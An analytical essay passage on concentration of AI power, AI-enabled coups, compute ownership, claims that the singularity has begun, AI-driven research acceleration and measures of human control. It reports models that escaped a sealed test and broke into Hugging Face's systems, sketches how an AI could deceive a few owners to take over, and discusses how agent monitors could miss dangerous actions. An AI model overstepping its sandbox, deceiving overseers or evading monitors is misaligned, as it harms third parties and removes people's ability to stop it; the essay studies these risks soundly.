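Training an AI model costs the same however many people later use it, which favours large firms. If a model costs 10 billion pounds to train, a firm with 100 million customers spends 100 pounds per customer on training, while a firm with one million customers spends 10,000 pounds. The larger firm can charge less or spend more on its next model.

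The machines are also becoming too expensive for most buyers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the hardware cost of the leading systems had roughly doubled every year since 2019. The most powerful system in March 2025, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 AI chips and cost about $7 billion. If the trend continued, the leading system in 2030 would cost $200 billion and need as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce.

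Even a collapse in AI investment might not reverse the concentration. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb weakened rivals unless regulators act first.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make it harder for a few people to concentrate control. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best of them have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, so exclusive leads in capability have been short. But running a model takes computers, and someone with a million chips can run a thousand times as many copies as someone with a thousand chips.

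*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) describes an ancient parallel. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power spread. AI would resemble bronze if winning a conflict required the newest model on the largest computer, and iron if a four-month-old copy on ordinary hardware were good enough.

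Wealth and computers are not enough to take control of a country as long as soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that an army later installs. A few people might also have sole access to AI that is far better at strategy, hacking or weapons design than anything their opponents have.

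Obedient machines could make it much less likely that refusals stop a coup. Suppose a coup needs ten commanders to obey, and each has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11 per cent. If obedient machines replace eight of them, the chance that the remaining two both obey is 64 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so they might all obey or all refuse, and the machines could then make less difference than this example suggests.

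Davidson and his colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups and check them for secret loyalties. If this worked, machines would take over soldiers' role of refusing unlawful orders. Owners would have less control over these machines, but the machines would help humanity's institutions keep control. So a perfectly obedient machine isn't always the safest one for collective control.

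### Why rulers might stop serving people

Rulers who no longer needed people might also stop looking after them. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Drago and Laine argue that states and companies serve people partly because they depend on those people. Once AI does the work, spending on schools no longer pays for itself through better workers. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse". Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

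Their most useful comparison, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were very poor when their autocrats came to power in the 1970s. Between 1995 and 2014, under the same rulers, both had resource income of slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person. Deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threat of revolt, which can lead a frightened ruler to provide public services to win support.

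Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect people from rulers with advanced AI, who could detect plots early and use drones against an uprising. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, since AI would keep improving and could replace even the people who run oil wells and ministries. They accept that cultures and institutions can resist economic incentives, but expect the incentives to shape society in the long run.

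The comparison also shows that people can be treated well without having control. Omanis got much better public services but still could not vote their sultan out, and generous owners in case C would leave everyone else in a similar position.

### The tech company singularity

Critch, whose "production web" described automated firms trading with one another, also proposed a threshold for a single company in 2022. He defined a "tech company singularity" as a technology company's transition into a "fully general tech company", one that could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year of effort, once its board and chief executive agreed to try. Critch predicted that this would happen between 2027 and 2033.

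The definition concerns what the company could do, so a company would qualify even if it stayed out of banking and medicine to avoid attention from regulators. It could reach the threshold before or after anyone built an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. The idea comes close to case C because a board and a chief executive, perhaps a dozen people, would make the choice.

A company that could lead any industry might still pay its taxes and obey the courts. Critch wants scientists, investors, regulators and the public to press companies to build controllable products instead of autonomous agents, which assumes that outsiders will still have some influence. He thinks humanity's best chance of survival is for a company to reach the threshold before human-level AI exists, and then help prevent autonomous versions of that AI. By his definition, a tech company singularity could happen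 while humanity kept collective control, and might help protect that control.

### Who owns companies and computers?

Corporate control was already highly concentrated before the current growth of AI. *The network of global corporate control* (Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston, 2011) started with 43,060 transnational companies from a 2007 database and followed the chains of shareholding up to their owners and down to their subsidiaries. The resulting network contained about 600,000 companies and shareholders and a million ownership links.

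Under the simplest rule for converting shares into control, whoever owns more than half of a company controls all of it. Suppose an investor owns 51 per cent of one company, which owns 51 per cent of a second, which owns 51 per cent of a third. The investor controls all three, but has a claim on only about 13 per cent of the third company's profits. Control can therefore be much more concentrated than wealth.

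Vitali and colleagues found that 737 shareholders, 0.61 per cent of the total, held 80 per cent of the control over the transnational companies, weighted by revenue. A group of 147 companies that largely owned one another held nearly 40 per cent of that control. The concentration was similar under three different rules for converting shares into control.

These figures measure a capacity to act together, which the companies may never have used. Vitali and colleagues say that no study had shown whether the group ever acted as a bloc, and that in theory financial institutions do not usually buy shares to exert control. Lehman Brothers, one of the top 50 holders of control in 2007, went bankrupt the following year in a financial crisis that the most powerful shareholders failed to prevent.

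AI computing has moved from governments to companies. In early 2019, the leading AI supercomputer belonged to an American government laboratory. Pilz and colleagues collected public data on about 500 systems and found that companies' share of the systems' combined performance rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The United States had about 75 per cent of the combined performance and China 15 per cent. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and a computer's location doesn't show who uses it, because customers can rent it from abroad.

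The research organisation Epoch AI estimates from chip sales, company disclosures and analysts' reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to its *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone owns about a quarter of the AI computing power sold since 2022.

The company that uses an AI chip often doesn't own it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented computing power to the cloud company that supplies it, even if an AI developer decides what runs on it. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* added estimates of chip use by the five leading developers, measured as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

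| Developer | Computing power used in December 2025 (90% range) | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million) | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64 million) | Meta |
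| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70 million) | SpaceX |

OpenAI probably used the most computing power but owned very little of it. A developer in this position decides what its models do, but its suppliers could refuse to renew their contracts. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI computing power probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so these five developers together do not direct most of the world's AI chips.

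### Why owning computing power is not controlling society

Owning computers does not give Google the power to tax, arrest or conscript anyone. Its data centres need land, electricity and new chips, all of which other people can withhold. Hindustan Times' *The small club of AI giants* (2026), which summarises a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a supply chain in which ASML, SK Hynix and TSMC hold chokepoints in chip equipment, memory and manufacturing. Governments can also act against owners. The same article reports that Chinese technology companies lost market value after regulatory reforms in the early 2020s.

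The five companies that own most of the computing power are rivals, so their combined share is a poor measure of what any one of them could impose on the others. Computing power would give its owners control over society if machines did the work of the police, the army and the civil service, and if outsiders could no longer cut off the owners' supplies. This could happen without any change in how much computing power each company owns.

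### Concentration as a stage towards machine control

An AI system that tried to gain control today would have to get past many governments, companies and armies, and any of them might notice and warn the others. In case C, it would have to deceive or displace only a few owners. They might be easy to deceive, because they would learn about the world mostly through their machines and might have dismissed the people who could have contradicted the machines.

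A group that seized power with AI would also have to trust machines with weapons and policing. By the time it succeeded, it would have removed many of the people who could resist if the machines later turned against it. A takeover by a few people could therefore remove most of the obstacles to a takeover by machines. Drago and Laine are especially worried about a single dominant actor, because if that actor is corrupt, or a later transfer of power fails, "there is no recourse".

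### Concentration as a safeguard

The opposite argument starts from Vinge's claim that rivalry would keep development going even if every government feared the result. A few owners might be able to stop, because each could watch the others and only a few would have to agree. A single dominant owner could stop without worrying that somebody else would overtake it. AI companies paused some of their own work in 2026, which shows that a few people can stop at least part of development.

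Large facilities are also easier to monitor than small ones. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the leading system in March 2025 used as much electricity as 250,000 households, which would be hard to hide. If anyone could run a superhuman system on a home computer, an agreement to stop would have to bind everybody, and one reckless person could release a system that nobody could recall.

### How many controllers are safest?

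The two arguments make different assumptions about what happens after one controller fails. Suppose each of five controllers has an independent 10 per cent chance a year of losing control of its machines. If the controllers can contain one another's failures, humanity might lose control only when at least three fail in the same year. But if a single escaped system could overpower everyone, one failure would be enough.

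| What a single failure does | Yearly risk with one controller | Yearly risk with five controllers |
|---|---|---|
| The other controllers can contain it, unless at least three fail | 10% | About 0.9% |
| It is enough to end human control | 10% | About 41% |

Spreading control is more than ten times safer in the first situation and about four times more dangerous in the second. The first is more plausible while AI systems are weak enough for people to contain, and the second could become more plausible as the systems grow stronger. The advantage of having five controllers also depends on their independence, so it would shrink if they all used the same AI model.

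Even in the second situation, having one controller is not safe, because a risk of 10 per cent a year adds up to about 65 per cent over ten years. The safeguard works only if the owners stop, or use their position to make the machines much safer. They may be reluctant to stop, because they would lose more money and power than anyone else.

If the few people who control the machines refused to stop, nobody could make them. Concentrating control could therefore keep some people in charge of the machines, but it could not preserve humanity's control through its institutions. Someone who cares about collective control could still accept the arrangement as the lesser danger, but would have to admit that humanity had given up its control to a few people to keep it from machines.

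Machines are easier to stop when they run in only a few places, but more dangerous when only a few people control them, because they have fewer people to deceive. The two can be separated, since the world could have a small number of large data centres that several independent public bodies could each shut down.

If there were five such bodies, and a dangerous system had a 10 per cent chance of deceiving each one independently, its chance of deceiving all five would be 1 in 100,000. The drawback would be unnecessary shutdowns. If each body had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly ordering one in any year, at least one would happen in about 41 per cent of years. Once hospitals and food supplies depended on the data centres, a mistaken shutdown could kill people, and governments might respond by taking the shutdown power away from most of the bodies.

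## What could be measured, and what do the measures show?

The heads of two leading AI companies have said that the singularity has already begun. In January 2026 Elon Musk said on a podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity". He called it a point of no return and expected it to bring extraordinary abundance (LaPresse, 2026). On 25 July Sam Altman said on another podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He thought it would be "awesome for the world" (Zahn, 2026).

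Both men had said similar things before. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), quotes Musk placing humanity on the "event horizon" of the singularity in February 2025, and Altman placing it past the event horizon that June. Musk has also missed his own dates. Electrek (2026) reports that in 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. This record is a reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't prove him wrong this time.

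An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Nick Bostrom points out that everything would still seem the same to someone falling through it. Musk could therefore be right even if daily life looks normal. But impressive new machines don't support his claim, because a point of no return depends on what people can still reverse.

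In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney replied to Altman that current systems fail both parts of Vinge's definition. They say a singularity needs machines that repeatedly improve themselves and that exceed human intelligence. A model's internal settings stay fixed once training ends, and a smarter model requires another training run, which people start. They add that there is no single scale of intelligence on which machines could overtake people.

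The point about fixed settings is accurate but proves less than suggested. A model can help design its successor without altering itself, just as a machine tool can help make a more accurate one. People can measure whether this speeds up progress.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist Nordhaus (2017) made an early attempt to test for a singularity in the whole economy. He defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. In his model, firms produce everything with labour and "information capital", such as computers and software.

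The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with the other when relative prices change. Suppose computing becomes half as expensive relative to labour. With an elasticity of 1.25, firms use about 2.4 times as much computing per worker, so they spend 19 per cent more on it relative to wages and its share of income rises. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use only about 1.7 times as much, so they spend 13 per cent less on it relative to wages and its share falls.

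The growth rate of output, g, is then

g = α(h + sY/K) + (1 − α)n

where α is capital's share of income, h is the yearly improvement in capital's productivity, s is the share of output that people invest, Y/K is output per unit of capital, and n is the growth of the labour force. If α falls towards 0, growth falls towards n, however fast computers improve. If α rises towards 1, growth approaches h + sY/K, and Y/K keeps rising because each computer does more. With h at 10 per cent and sY/K starting at 5 per cent, growth would rise from 15 per cent to 23 per cent after ten years and 44 per cent after twenty, even though h never changed.

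Nordhaus compared the model's predictions with American data.

| Prediction if a singularity is approaching | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80 per cent only around 2100 |
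| Capital is rising relative to output | Falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Rising slowly | Positive, but more than a century away |
| Hidden gains from computing appear as faster productivity growth in other industries | No broad increase | Negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* counts four of the six predictions as rejected, but this slightly overstates the result because Nordhaus rated one of the four ambiguous.

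These results are dated because the data stop around 2015, before companies had built any of today's AI systems. The tests would also not detect a speed-up inside a few laboratories until it had spread through the national economy.

The measures show little about control. In Nordhaus's model, wages rise quickly near a singularity while labour's share of income shrinks to almost nothing, and he notes that people could still receive the income from capital through company ownership or taxes. His figure for American defence spending is more relevant to control. Over two decades, pay had slightly increased its share of that spending, so the armed forces were not yet replacing people with machines on a large scale. An army that needs soldiers can still face refusals to follow orders. An updated figure would be useful.

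### How much AI research does AI do?

Anthropic now publishes an "R&D Automation Index", which measures how much of its research and development Claude does. Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

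Anthropic assessed itself using its own product, Claude. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (凤凰网, 2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude analyzed how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

The share of tasks done by AI also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If Claude did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The slowest step limits the whole process, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic.

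The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on a broad set of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. On a simple reading, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

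| Finding | Who produced it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of research and development | Anthropic, with Claude as the grader | Measures shares of work, not speed |
| Users of the best internal model feel about 12 times as productive | Anthropic's staff, in informal polls and interviews | People judge their own productivity badly |
| Progress is at least 1.5 times as fast | Anthropic, in the technical report on its Opus 5.5 model | Self-reported |
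| Progress is 1.9 times as fast | METR, from Anthropic's data | Outsiders cannot check most of the key evidence |

The employees' estimate is far above METR's, but both could be roughly right if only about half of the work that determines progress went twelve times faster. The employees' figure may also be inaccurate. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a survey of the company's staff provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions inaccurately.

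METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, which makes METR's own figure harder to check. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argues that publishing the details would show rivals how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement and on what Anthropic allows METR to publish.

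AI might have nearly doubled the speed of research once without making each later improvement come sooner, so the speedup does not show that an intelligence explosion has started. However, METR found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year. The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes that the work people still do can also be automated soon.

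In October, Klainerman expected humans to keep making the major improvements in AI. METR's findings support him on autonomy, because AI working on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training. But they also show that AI can speed up research greatly while people still direct it. Riemer and Peter's observation that people start every training run is therefore a weak argument against claims of acceleration. At Anthropic, at least, AI progress has accelerated, and AI is probably the main reason.

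### Discontinuity, superintelligence and prediction

The other criteria give Altman and Musk less support. A 1.9-fold speedup in benchmark progress is small compared with Hanson's earlier breaks in growth. World output doubled about 144 times as fast in the industrial era as in the farming era. The comparison is rough because benchmark scores and output measure different things, but nothing yet resembles a break on that scale.

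No current AI system outperforms the best people at nearly everything, as a superintelligence would, but some do extraordinary things in a few subjects. In September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. Klainerman thinks many of the results are correct but says proving theorems is only part of mathematics. Bostrom compares using a current system to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day in the job. Riemer and Peter observe that AI is still hopeless at some tasks any child can do. They go too far in concluding that it makes no sense to ask whether people or machines are more intelligent, because a machine that outperformed the best people at nearly everything would be more intelligent even if there were no single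 scale of intelligence.

Forecasters have made mistakes in both directions. Musk expected artificial general intelligence too soon, while the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi. These look like ordinary forecasting errors, not signs of a horizon beyond which all forecasts fail.

### Four indicators of control

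None of these figures shows whether people could stop the machines. The definition by loss of collective control suggests four things to measure: whether people can stop a system, how long stopping it takes, what stopping it costs, and who can order it stopped.

A written shutdown plan is weak evidence that people can stop a system. Drills are better evidence if the operators don't know the date in advance and really switch something off. The measured response time should start at the first dangerous action, not at the order to stop, because staff have to notice a problem before they can stop it. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, or about 370 a second. At that rate, they would make more than 1.3 million further decisions if staff took an hour to notice a problem and stop every agent.

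The damage counted includes any harm from the shutdown itself, such as a hospital losing its records. If a one-day shutdown did more damage every year, people would be losing control even if every drill succeeded. The last indicator distinguishes a company's control from humanity's. Humanity has control only if a court, a regulator or another institution that answers to the public can order a stop and have the order obeyed.

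Some companies already publish part of this information. Anthropic says that an automatic monitor checks all its agents' actions on its most-used internal platform before they take effect. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the monitor blocked more than 21,000 decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people.

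The blocking rate is hard to interpret. Assuming every block was correct, a monitor that catches 99 per cent of dangerous actions would have missed about 200 in the month, and one that catches 10 per cent would have missed about 190,000. Anthropic would report the same blocking rate in both cases. The company could find out more by planting harmless imitations of dangerous actions and publishing how many the monitor caught.

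### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking abilities of two of its models in a sealed environment. The models escaped to the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them complete the test. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* dates the breach to 11 July. Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post about recent AI advances, including this breach.

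In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the technology analyst Brian Jackson says that escaping and getting out of control would be one part of a singularity, but that the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models were trying to finish a task people had given them. Riemer and Peter similarly blame OpenAI's security and say that talk of an agent "going rogue" excuses the company.

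They are right about responsibility, but Jackson's condition about goals is too strict for a definition by loss of control. If nobody could stop a machine, humanity would have lost control of it even if it was still pursuing the goal it was originally given. His better argument is that OpenAI was able to shut the models down.

OpenAI temporarily lost control of two of its models, and Hugging Face lost control of some of its own systems. Both losses were local, and people ended them. If OpenAI had failed to regain control, network providers, the police and the courts could still have acted. The breach is therefore evidence about how well one company contained its models, but it does not show a collective loss of control.

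The breach does show that a company can lose control of a system for a while without knowing it, and would then have no reason to use its off switch. OpenAI's public account came more than a week after the breach. According to Hoque, in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins*, Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three similar cases involving Claude.

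### What a company's pause proves

Ghaffary reported in September, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that OpenAI had paused some of its training because of the breach. The pause shows that OpenAI was able and willing to stop part of its own work, but not that anyone else could have forced it to.

| Indicator | Hugging Face breach | OpenAI's training pause | A worldwide pause |
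|---|---|---|---|
| Can people stop it? | Yes | Yes, for some training | Untested |
| How long does it take? | More than a week until the public knew | As long as OpenAI needs to carry out its own decision | As long as companies and governments need to agree |
| What does it cost? | An interrupted test, besides the harm to Hugging Face | Lost training time, and perhaps ground to rivals | Delayed benefits, and a large advantage for anyone who cheats |
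| Who can order it? | OpenAI | OpenAI | No single body |

A pause by one company may barely slow the progress of the world's best AI. Suppose the leading company is one month ahead of its nearest rival and stops for three months. The best system stops improving for one month, until the rival catches up, and then improves on the rival's schedule. The three-month pause delays progress by one month and changes who leads. Anthropic has made the same point.

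A wider pause would need rules about what starts and ends it and who oversees it. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports Anthropic's view that such a pause might require something like Cold War nuclear arms treaties, although training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the leading laboratories would have to take part and credibly show that they had stopped.

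Political agreement is missing too. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump rejected the idea of new rules. Under an American executive order, the government asks companies to let it evaluate their products before a wide release. Amodei has proposed also letting the government block unsafe ones.

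This does not mean that humanity has already lost control, because Congress could still pass a law and governments could still cut off a data centre's electricity. Marcus wrote that people can "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that greed is the main reason they don't. He is probably right about each separate system, but how long it takes to act also matters. If a law took a year to pass, Anthropic could meanwhile make as much progress as it used to make in about two years.

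A drill could test collective control directly. Governments could order every large training run to stop for one day and send inspectors to check. The cost would be small. If some laboratories refused, or hid their runs from the inspectors, governments could not yet enforce a longer pause.
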